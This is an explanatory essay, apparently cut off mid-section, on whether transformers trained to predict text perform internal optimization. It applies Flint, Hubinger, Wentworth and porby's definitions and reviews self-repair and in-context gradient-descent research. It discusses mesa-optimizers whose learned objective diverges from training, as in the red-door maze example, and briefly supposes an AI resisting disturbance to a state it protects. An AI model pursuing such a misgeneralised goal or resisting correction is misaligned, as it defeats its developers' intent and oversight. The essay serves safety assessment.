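# Applying Definitions of Internal Optimization to Transformers Trained to Predict

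## What is being judged: predictors, optimizers and preferences about the world

In machine learning, optimization usually refers to training, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until the network scores well on some measure. Researchers in AI safety have also asked whether the trained network might itself optimize each time it runs, for instance by considering several plans and choosing the best. They worry because the criterion the network uses could differ from the one its developers trained it on, and a capable system that optimizes for the wrong criterion could do irreversible damage.

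Language models make the question harder to answer. A language model begins as a predictor, a network trained only to give accurate probabilities for the next item in a sequence. This task does not require it to bring about any outcome. Yet a network that has to predict the moves of strong chess players may do better if it computes which moves are good, which resembles optimization. Whether this counts as optimization depends on which of several definitions is used. Even if it does, that would not establish that the network prefers some states of the world to others.

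### How a predictor works

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a training text, the network gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Gradient descent then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. The predictions do not change the training text, so position eleven holds the same token whatever the network outputs at position ten. Developers often add later stages of training that reward helpful answers or completed tasks, after which the network is no longer a predictor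 in this strict sense.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, with the weights fixed throughout. In the transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, the pass turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), sends the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the final vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of what happens in between. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Gaperon, the language model in the experiments of *Language-Switching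 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. The prediction of the next token comes from the last position, the only one with access to the whole input.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel. Each head compares a position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses the weights to average the "value" vectors from those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the stream at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time.

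A forward pass outputs probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again, repeating these steps to generate a rollout. An optimization procedure inside a single forward pass of Gaperon would have to fit into 32 successive layers. A rollout does not have this limit, because each new token can carry forward the results of earlier passes. An assessor may therefore find optimization in a rollout even if there is none in a single forward pass.

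### Reading a quantity and changing it

Researchers rely heavily on probes to learn what a network computes between input and output. A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, trained to recover some quantity from the network's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. If a probe can recover a knight's position from the residual stream of a chess network, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers have to intervene by overwriting, removing or adding to activations partway through a forward pass and measuring how the output changes.

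*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example of the gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses. The researchers trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes recovered the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. On harder versions of the task, the depth probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet deleting the directions in the residual stream that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. Deleting a few distance directions also had almost no effect, although deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy substantially. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner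 lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

They also worked in the other direction, pasting activations from a clean run into a run on a corrupted input, a technique called activation patching. This restored no correct answers when done before the second layer's attention step, but restored all of them when done after it, at the position of the closing bracket. So the network retrieves the matching bracket during that attention step.

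The negative result should be interpreted cautiously. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the query and key vectors instead, they found that the depth and distance directions do help determine where the second layer attends. Deleting something in one place without effect is therefore weak evidence that the network never uses it. The networks were also tiny, and the task depends on fetching one token, which may favor a single decisive link over computation spread across many parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, defines a circuit as a small set of connected internal variables sufficient to reproduce a behavior "under specified interventions". An assessor who reports that a network contains a search procedure should likewise state which interventions support the claim.

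### Three definitions of an optimizer

In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move to a small set of target states from any point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies. So does a computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent, because it will still converge on the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate mid-run. Billiard balls in motion do not, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. Flint's definition applies to the whole system, including whatever is acted on, and doesn't require a separate part that does the optimizing. Critics object that almost anything can qualify if the assessor can choose how to describe the states.

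The ball fails the narrower test in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. When training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a smaller agent inside it.

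In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well by it. Its key feature is retargetability, meaning that the same process can plan for a different goal when given one as input. The route-finding algorithm A*, for example, accepts any start and end point on a map. It can also call itself on subproblems, so a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same routine to plan the leg to Sacramento. Flint's account also includes retargetability, as one of the dimensions on which optimizing systems differ. Changing a few memory registers can send a robot to a different destination, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor.

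Wentworth argued against picturing search as listing complete candidates and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a gap in the calendar and then picks a store, without ever comparing whole plans. If networks search this way, a test that looks only for a list of complete candidates will miss it. The definition could also be too inclusive. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, noted that it seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which is a fixed calculation that weighs no alternatives. Anyone applying the definition has to decide how broad a "fairly broad" range of goals must be.

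### Being optimized and optimizing

Water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with a tight cap than in one with a loose cap or none. If optimizing an outcome only means making it far more likely, the cap is an optimizer. Daniel Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, rejects that conclusion in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* because the cap is a rigid object that somebody designed for a purpose. Hubinger and colleagues draw the distinction that later tests rely on. They count the designer as the optimizer, because the designer searched through possible objects for one that would hold water and the cap does no searching. Flint also excludes the cap, but for a different reason. The cap keeps water in but doesn't draw it in, so the set of target states is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

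Gradient descent optimizes every predictor for low loss, just as the designer optimizes the bottle cap. We can't tell from this alone whether the predictor itself optimizes anything.

Filan's other example is his liver. Without a working liver he could not earn money, and it is hard to think of anything it could do differently that would raise his bank balance further, yet it seems wrong to call it an optimizer of his bank balance. By the same reasoning, if removing a component ruins a network's play, the play depends on that component, but this is far from enough to show that the component searches for winning moves. Filan hoped for a definition that could be checked by inspecting an algorithm without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

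Talk of a network's "goal" can also conflate three objectives that Hubinger and colleagues distinguish. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects the network, which for a predictor is the next-token loss. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search, so a network that does not search has none. The behavioral objective is whatever the outputs appear to serve, or more formally, what a perfect method of inferring goals from behavior would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but that objective is uninformative.

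Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and its training rewards it for reaching a door. An agent that internally searches for routes to red things would receive full reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it would walk to the furniture. The base objective is reaching doors, and the mesa-objective is reaching red things. As long as the doors stay red, the agent's behavior fits both objectives.

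### Why an internal verdict and a behavioral one can differ

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. Hubinger gave two reasons for this choice in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. First, a network that searches and a network that relies on rules of thumb can give identical outputs throughout training and then act very differently in a new situation, so their training outputs aren't enough to tell them apart. Second, estimating how likely training is to produce optimizers requires knowing what they look like inside, because gradient descent is more likely to produce some internal structures than others even when they perform equally well.

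The pseudonymous writer porby (2023), in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, starts from the other end. The definition of a goal agnostic system has two parts:

- A random sample of the system's behavior has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimizing process with incorrigible preferences about the outside world, that is, preferences it would not let anyone correct.
- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that hold whatever the input. The best description of it is an agent with a consistent utility function that gives positive value only to matching outputs to inputs.

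porby uses "negligible" to mean something closer to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash than to one in a thousand. The first part is needed because the second is too easy to satisfy. porby imagines a machine with a switch, where one setting does nothing and the other produces the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preference about the world, but nobody should want it. The phrase "best description" also matters, because one can always write down a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does, as with the bottle cap. porby accepts that the existence of such a description proves nothing.

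This definition concerns behavior and leaves the implementation largely open. porby says that a goal agnostic system is not directly running an optimizer toward a goal about the outside world, but also thinks that strong predictors almost certainly run optimization processes internally as part of predicting. If such a process searches for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, but it may still be goal agnostic. A network can also be neither a mesa-optimizer nor goal agnostic. porby says that a network trained to predict one particular human perfectly under all conditions would not be goal agnostic, because humans have preferences about the world and the network's outputs would reproduce them. This would hold even if the network made its predictions using rules of thumb and no search.

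Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming a link between search and goals. Their ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They consider it reasonable to assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but grant that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient. For an assessor, this means that search inside a predictor might serve a narrow purpose in one kind of text and have no bearing on the rest of its outputs. A predictor might also push consistently in one direction even if nobody can find search in it.

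An assessment therefore has to build and compare three profiles of the same network. The internal profile uses probes and interventions to describe what the network computes. The behavioral profile describes its outputs over a wide range of inputs, and the incentive profile describes what training rewards. For example, a network trained on records of chess games may or may not look several moves ahead internally. It may play like someone trying to win, or it may play badly whenever the record so far suggests a weak player. Training rewards it for predicting the move the recorded player made, regardless of whether the move was good.

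Flint's definition is the natural one to apply first because the assessor has to specify whether the system is a forward pass, a rollout, or a rollout together with the people and programs that respond to it. Every later result depends on that choice. The assessor can then look for particular mechanisms, starting with optimization that learns from examples in the input and moving on to search over moves or paths, where games and mazes have known right answers. If a candidate process turns up, the assessor can look for an explicit representation of its objective and try to replace that objective with a different one. The next step is to ask whether the objective concerns the outside world or only the next output, and the last is to compare the findings with behavior and training incentives.

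## Choosing the system and testing whether it returns to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system in terms of four things, each of which an assessor has to specify before running any test: the state space, which contains every configuration the system could be in; the target set; the basin of attraction, which contains the target set and is larger; and the disturbances, which are changes to the system's state partway through its run.

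A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant in theory, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will by definition reach the target set. But nobody knows a neural network's basin in advance, so an assessor disturbs the network to find out where the basin ends.

### A worked example

Flint's main example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent. The program minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a small multiple of the slope from its current estimate. With a multiple of 0.05, the rule is:

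x → x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.2. The next two are 1.334 and 1.393, approaching 1.414. If someone then uses a debugger to overwrite 1.393 with 2.0, the slope becomes 16, so the program subtracts 0.8 and returns to 1.2. It then repeats 1.334 and 1.393 before reaching 1.410 and 1.413. Near the answer, each step reduces the remaining error to about a fifth of its previous size. The disturbance delays the program by a few steps but doesn't change the final answer.

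Flint gives the basin as every number the variable can hold, which is too broad. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. From a negative start it can settle on −√2, which minimizes the function equally well. With a multiple of 0.05, overwriting the estimate with 3.0 sends it to −1.2 and then to −√2, while overwriting it with 4.0 sends it to −7.2 and then to about 65, after which it grows without limit. Flint's own code uses a multiple of 0.001, which is safer, but its estimates also grow without limit if they start more than about 22 from zero. An assessor has to measure the basin rather than assume it, even for a program of a few lines.

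Flint proposes measuring an optimizing system's robustness by the number of dimensions along which it can recover from a disturbance and the size of the disturbance it can recover from along each. A ball rolling into a valley can recover from changes to its position and speed, but it stops being an optimizing system if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but also more fragile, since flipping one bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

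The robot also illustrates what Flint calls duality, the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. The robot and ball divide cleanly because the robot optimizes and the ball is what it acts on. We can't divide a tree this way, although it grows toward its full size even after someone cuts it down to the base of the trunk. In a transformer that is generating text, the obvious division is between the weights, which stay fixed, and the activations or text, which change.

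### Where to draw the boundary

The same object can pass or fail the test depending on what the assessor includes in the system. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a nudge puts it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to go back. But if we include the thin upper atmosphere and take the target set to be wreckage on the Earth's surface, the satellite resembles the ball in the valley, because drag will bring it down from a wide range of low orbits. If we instead include thrusters and a controller, the satellite returns to its chosen orbit after a nudge.

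For a language model, there are three main options.

| System | State | Time | Example of a disturbance | What a return would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | The residual stream | Layers | Overwriting activations at one layer | Later layers shrink the difference |
| Rollout | The text so far | Tokens | Replacing a word or number | Later text reaches the same kind of ending |
| Model with users or tools | The text plus files, programs and people | Turns or tool calls | Changing a file | The whole arrangement restores the outcome |

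A rollout only adds to its text, so it can never return exactly to an earlier state. The target set therefore has to be defined by a feature of the text, such as whether it ends in the right answer. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in several written steps, and the assessor changes an intermediate result from 17 to 71. If the model notices the error and still reaches the right answer, this looks like a return to the target. Because sampling is random, the assessor needs to run many rollouts with and without the change and compare how often each group ends in the right answer.

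A model might also answer correctly after an inserted error because it computes the answer directly from the question, without using the written steps. Flint notes a similar case in ordinary programs, where overwriting a variable may have no effect because the program never uses it. One control is to insert the error immediately before the final answer, leaving no room for a correction. If the model answers wrongly there but correctly when it has several more sentences to write first, the intermediate result mattered and the later text corrected the error. If it answers correctly in both cases, the experiment probably changed something the answer doesn't depend on.

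Drawing the system boundary as widely as possible makes the test easiest to pass, but the result is hardest to interpret. For example, a program could write code by choosing characters at random, run a set of tests on it, and stop only when the tests pass. Given unlimited time, it would reach working code from any starting point, even if someone kept deleting its work. The whole program is an optimizing system, but its random generator has no tendency toward working code. Replacing the generator with a language model would make the program reach working code much faster, but the test loop would still account for some of the robustness.

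Flint would not try to say how much of the optimization belongs to the model. He thinks asking which part of such a system is the optimizer is often like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He answers Filan's puzzle about the liver by saying that a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is necessary to it but is not "the" optimizer. This position on the definition is reasonable, but it means that showing a model with its tools is an optimizing system does not show that the model alone is one. An assessor can at least remove parts one at a time, for instance by hiding the test results from the model, and check whether the system still recovers.

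### Whether a forward pass returns to anything

Flint lists a feed-forward neural network that recognizes faces as an AI system that is not an optimizing system. He does not go through the reasons, but the obvious one is that such a network computes its answer once and stops, with no running estimate to correct. This is less clear for a deep transformer, because each layer's addition to the residual stream has the same form as a step of gradient descent, which reads the current estimate and adds a correction.

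A transformer's forward pass only partly resembles gradient descent. Gradient descent applies the same rule at every step, so the rule that corrected one error is still there to correct the next. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a model that can correct an error at layer 18 may not be able to at layer 20. The forward pass also ends after a fixed number of layers. This doesn't necessarily disqualify it, because Flint allows a version of the definition in which a system only has to approach its target up to some stated time.

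To test a forward pass, the assessor can add a vector to the residual stream at one layer, then compare the disturbed and undisturbed runs at each later layer. An unchanged output is not enough to show that the stream returned to its original path, because activation space may contain stable regions in which small disturbances barely change the output. Within such a region, the stream may remain as far from its original path as the added vector left it.

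The difference made by the assessor's push can shrink as a share of the stream even if later layers do nothing to correct it, which can mislead the assessor. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the push has length 10, or 10% of the stream. If later layers increase the stream's length to 400 and leave the push unchanged, the push falls to 2.5%. The assessor should therefore record both the absolute size of the difference and its share of the stream.

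The test's result also depends on which activations the assessor overwrites. When Sharma and colleagues pasted clean activations into their bracket-matching transformers after the second layer's attention step, the pasted activations determined the output, and the network did not return to the answer that the corrupted input would have produced. Few operations remained after that step, so this result is weak evidence about deeper networks. In a deeper network, if the assessor replaces the residual stream at only one position, later attention heads may recover the lost information from other positions, but if the assessor replaces it at every position, the network has no information about the original input left to use.

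### Self-repair after removing a component

A layer writes to the residual stream only once in a forward pass, so removing its output displaces the stream at that depth. Researchers who remove components to learn what those components do are therefore also running Flint's test. They have found a partial recovery, which they call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, meaning how much the layer's output directly added to the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the token the model favored. They also measured how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers,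 the fall was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also rely on the original output.

Later layers were compensating for the removed one. In one example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the favored token's score than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation was also regular. At layer 23, a straight line relating it to the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance. Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches networks to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model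 was trained without dropout.

These figures come from short factual prompts and from removing entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single attention heads and used ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

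A forward pass recovers from some disturbances, but whether it returns to a target depends on the mechanism. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the recovery to a step just before the final scores are computed, where a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the divisor shrinks and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores. For one head in a model with 160 million parameters, the researchers looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor shrank on about 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when it was replaced with zeros. By a rough measure, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The rescaling does not depend on whether the answer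 is right. An assessor can keep it out of the results by holding the divisor at its original value and by not using zeros as the replacement.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that cancel what earlier components wrote. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. This only looks like recovery, because the same neurons also reduce the head's normal contribution by 70%. Relative to the signal that survives, the loss is as large as it would be without them. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, and that these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head they studied closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

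McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate this kind of cancellation from real replacement. With complete cancellation, the output is zero for every input, so removing the first component doesn't change it. With replacement, a second component contributes nothing while the first one works and supplies the missing value when it fails, so the output stays at the correct value for the input. Only replacement preserves the answer, but it may work in only one direction, because a backup that fills a gap won't necessarily remove an excess. An assessor should therefore push the token's score up as well as down, to test whether the model corrects errors in both directions as the √2 program does.

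It would also help to test prompts that the intact model answers incorrectly. If later layers restore its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones, then they return, at most, to the model's usual output, and "the correct token" is a poor description of the target set.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis that would make self-repair less surprising and bring the forward pass closer to Flint's definition. On the iterative inference hypothesis, the stream holds a guess at the next token, and many components act to reduce its error. If one component fails to do a job, the signal that the job needs doing is still in the stream, and a later component can respond to it. As evidence, the researchers describe heads that take over a name-copying task when the earlier heads that normally do it are missing. They also found heads that write less of their usual output when the researchers have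 already added that output to the stream.

There is also substantial evidence against the hypothesis. Heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, and some tasks depend on several components working in a fixed order. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned self-repair, but later warned that much of it could be a side effect of forcing networks into internal states that no real input would produce. On this evidence, a forward pass partly compensates for some disturbances, mainly in its later layers and unevenly across tokens. This is much less than the √2 program does, since that program reaches the same answer even after a disturbance.

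### Loops in generated text

Rollouts can converge much more strikingly when a language model gets stuck repeating a phrase, as sometimes happens if it always picks its most probable next token. Each repetition makes another more probable, because the model has learned that text which has repeated several times tends to keep repeating. If we take the state to be the last hundred tokens, many different openings lead to a few repeating endings. If someone inserts a stray word, the model may well return to the loop. A model that does this passes Flint's test, because it has a small target set and a large basin, and it recovers from disturbances. But there is no reason to think the loop is a goal in any sense that would worry a safety researcher.

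If a program has a model paraphrase a passage and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, the model can also settle into cycling through the same few versions. This setup suits Flint's definition better than an ordinary rollout does, because each round starts from the latest version alone, so the state can return to exactly what it was. The definition allows a target set to contain several states that the system visits in turn.

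However, a cycle is a target only if it draws in nearby states. Flint rules out the satellite in one passage but elsewhere gives it as an example of a system that loops stably through its target states. To test a cycle, an assessor can change a few words in one version and continue paraphrasing. If the model goes back to the original cycle, that cycle is a target with a basin. If it settles into a new cycle built around the changed words, it is behaving like the nudged satellite. The assessor should also count the cycles. If every starting passage leads to its own cycle, each basin may contain little more than different wordings of one passage, and the model as a whole isn't moving toward any particular target.

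### Systems that pass too easily

Similar false positives appear throughout physics. After one end of a metal bar is heated, the bar's temperature evens out, even if the bar is heated again partway through. The bar moves from a vast range of temperature patterns to a tiny set of uniform ones, so it seems to qualify as an optimizing system. Flint considers the same problem for the whole universe, which tends toward disorder, and replies that disordered states make up nearly all possible states. The target set is therefore almost as large as the basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

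The same reply works for the bar only if we count arrangements of atoms. Nearly all arrangements with a given total energy look uniform in temperature, but uniform patterns are rare among all possible temperature patterns. Flint insists on describing systems physically, which would settle the matter for the bar, but no one assesses a transformer by counting arrangements of atoms in a chip. Anyone who uses residual streams or text instead has chosen a summary of the physical state, and a different summary could change the verdict.

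An assessor could manufacture a positive result by adding a thousand dummy variables to any system and resetting them to zero at every step. If each variable could start at any of ten values, the number of possible starting states would grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 1,000, while the target set would stay the same size. The system would then look like an extremely powerful optimizer, though its useful behavior would not have changed. One proposed remedy is to require the simplest adequate description of the state, but two people may disagree about which description is simplest. For a transformer, a more practical rule is to count a variable only if disturbing it changes what happens next. This rule excludes the dummy variables, as well as stretches of text that have no influence on the model's output.

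*Defining optimization* lists two related difficulties. The first is that simple systems with attractors (states that a system settles into) count as optimizing under most definitions, although people usually care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive. The second is that after watching any system, we can always say that whatever happened was its target. The article does not treat the second difficulty as a serious challenge, but it is a hazard in experiments, where the assessor often sees the results before describing them. The best protection is to write down the target set first and then apply disturbances that were not used to choose it.

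### Solvers with nothing to disturb

The definition also misses some systems that we would call optimizers. Suppose two programs each look for the value of x that minimizes (x − 3)². The first approaches 3 by gradient descent. The second sets the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solves for x in one step. Both solve the same optimization problem, but the second has no running estimate to correct, so if someone overwrites one of its intermediate results, its final answer will be wrong.

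When a reader raised this kind of case, Flint called it fascinating and asked why involving time should count against a definition. One could defend the definition by treating the computer's state before the program runs as the starting point, since running the program still takes the computer from one state to another. Critics replied that this starting state may have nothing in common with the target set, whereas Flint's definition requires the target set to lie inside the basin.

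Widening the system's boundary can change the result, because a larger system that calls the one-step solver again whenever conditions change can recover from disturbances even though the solver can't. For example, a chess program that works out each move from scratch will respond to the current board, even after someone has moved a piece. An assessor who finds no return within a transformer's forward pass should therefore still test the rollout. The negative result also doesn't show whether the pass computes a best option directly. Wentworth's broad notion of search might include such a calculation, but Flint's test would not detect it.

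The test also misses systems whose goal is to keep things as they are. A capable AI system might protect the position of the pieces on a chessboard for as long as it can, but not try to restore them once they move. Its target set is the same as its basin, so it fails the test for the same reason as the bottle cap. An assessor who suspects such a goal has to measure resistance to disturbances, because there won't be any recovery to measure.

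### Scoring states instead of drawing a line around them

Several readers of the essay suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives every state a score. The assessor would then check whether the system tends to raise its score and resumes doing so after a disturbance. This makes sense for goals without an end point. A traveler who wants to go as fast as possible never completes the goal, because going faster would always be better. Flint has the same problem with the example of a person earning money, and notes that a bank balance has no upper limit.

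Scores are also more informative than target sets for language models. Suppose a coding model's work passes 40 of 50 tests, drops to 25 after someone damages it, and then climbs back to 38. The model has recovered most of what it lost, but a target set of "all tests pass" would count both the original work and the recovery as failures. Using a utility function would also remove the need to say how small a target set must be, which the definition leaves open. The assessor would still have to choose a boundary and, as with a target set, fix the score in advance to reduce the risk of after-the-fact explanations.

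The reviewer who noticed the redundancy in Flint's essay also favored utility functions, but thought the definition had a larger gap because it didn't require learning. In the reviewer's account, an agent combines optimization with learning, so it can steer toward an outcome in a whole class of environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the risks from "optimizing systems" would include pandemics and runaway warming, which call for quite different responses. The √2 program doesn't learn anything, because it only solves the one problem its author wrote into it. The heated bar and the repeating phrase don't learn either. A transformer's weights are fixed while it runs, so any learning about a new problem during a run has to take place in its activations or in the text it writes.

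## Testing for optimization that learns from the context

A language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will often supply the French for the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning. Several groups have argued that transformers do it by running an optimization procedure inside the forward pass. On this account, the activations hold a small model of the context, and successive layers improve that model.

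In small networks, optimization that learns from the context is the strongest case of optimization inside a predictor, because researchers can write down the suspected algorithm and compare the network with it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) did this with transformers trained only to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. Each item was a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix and adding some random noise gave the next item. Every sequence had a new matrix, so to predict well, a network had to infer the matrix from the sequence instead of memorizing one.

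### The loss inside the forward pass

Call the items seen so far s₁, s₂, and so on up to sₜ. One way to predict the next item is to find a matrix Φ that turns each item into its successor as accurately as possible, then apply it to sₜ. The in-context loss measures how badly a given Φ does this:

Lₜ(Φ) = ½‖s₂ − Φs₁‖² + ½‖s₃ − Φs₂‖² + … + ½‖sₜ − Φsₜ₋₁‖²

Here Φsᵢ is the prediction Φ makes from item i, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared errors over all the numbers in the item. The hypothesis is that the network lowers Lₜ during its forward pass and then outputs Φsₜ. Unlike the training loss, Lₜ covers a single sequence, and lowering it changes Φ but not the network's weights.

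Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each item is a single number and Φ is therefore a single number too. The context contains two pairs, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4, so the loss is:

½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)² = 2.5(2 − Φ)²

The loss reaches zero at Φ = 2, the doubling rule. Its gradient, or slope, is 5(Φ − 2). If the estimate starts at 0, the gradient is −10, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 1.0. The prediction for the last item is then 1.0 × 4 = 4. The right answer is 8, so one step moves the prediction halfway from 0 to the right answer.

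### One gradient step in one attention head

Von Oswald and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a single linear attention head can make the same prediction. Linear attention does not convert match scores into weights that sum to one, as attention usually does. The head multiplies each value vector by its raw match score and adds the results.

The construction also needs each position t to hold three things side by side: an initial prediction Φ₀sₜ, where Φ₀ is the starting estimate, the current item sₜ, and the previous item sₜ₋₁. The head's weights then do the following:

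- The query is the current item at the position making the prediction.
- The key at each position is the previous item stored there.
- The value at each position is η(current item − Φ₀ × previous item), where η is the learning rate. This is the starting estimate's error on that pair, scaled by the rate.

The head adds its result to the initial prediction. According to the proposition, this changes the prediction from Φ₀sₜ to (Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀))sₜ, where ∇Lₜ(Φ₀) is the gradient of the in-context loss at the starting estimate Φ₀. This is exactly the prediction you would get by updating Φ₀ with one step of gradient descent and applying the result to sₜ.

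In the example, Φ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and the query is 4. The first position has no previous item, so its key is zero and it contributes nothing.

| Position | Key (previous item) | Match with query | Value (0.1 × current item) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The contributions add up to 4, the same prediction as before, but the estimate of 1.0 appears nowhere in this calculation. The head computes the prediction directly from the context, so an assessor who searched the activations for 1.0 would not find it, even though the head has carried out the gradient step exactly.

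### Repeated steps and a moving target

Ordinary gradient descent would continue from 1.0, where the gradient is −5, to 1.5. Suppose someone now overwrites the estimate with 3. The gradient becomes 5, and the next two steps give 2.5 and 2.25. The distance from 2 halves at every step, whether the estimate is above or below 2, so this idealized procedure returns to its target after a disturbance, as Flint's definition requires.

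Changing the context to 1, 3, 9, by contrast, moves the target from 2 to 3, although the procedure stays the same. The loss becomes 5(3 − Φ)², and a step at the same rate takes the estimate straight to 3, which gives a prediction of 27. An assessor can use this contrast as a test. If a network is fitting its context, overwriting its running estimate should leave the final answer almost unchanged, while editing the context should change the answer by an amount the assessor can calculate beforehand.

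The test can miss a real optimization procedure if it uses much larger numbers than the network was trained on, because the network's rate will suit its training sequences. For instance, extending the example to 1, 2, 4, 8 raises the gradient from 5(Φ − 2) to 21(Φ − 2). With a rate of 0.1, each step then overshoots so far that the error grows by 10%. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly used rules that rotate or reflect an item without changing its length, which keeps the numbers on a similar scale.

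### Why stacking layers gives a different algorithm

Two such layers don't perform two steps of gradient descent in a language model, because its attention is causal and no position sees later ones. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences for stacked linear attention layers.

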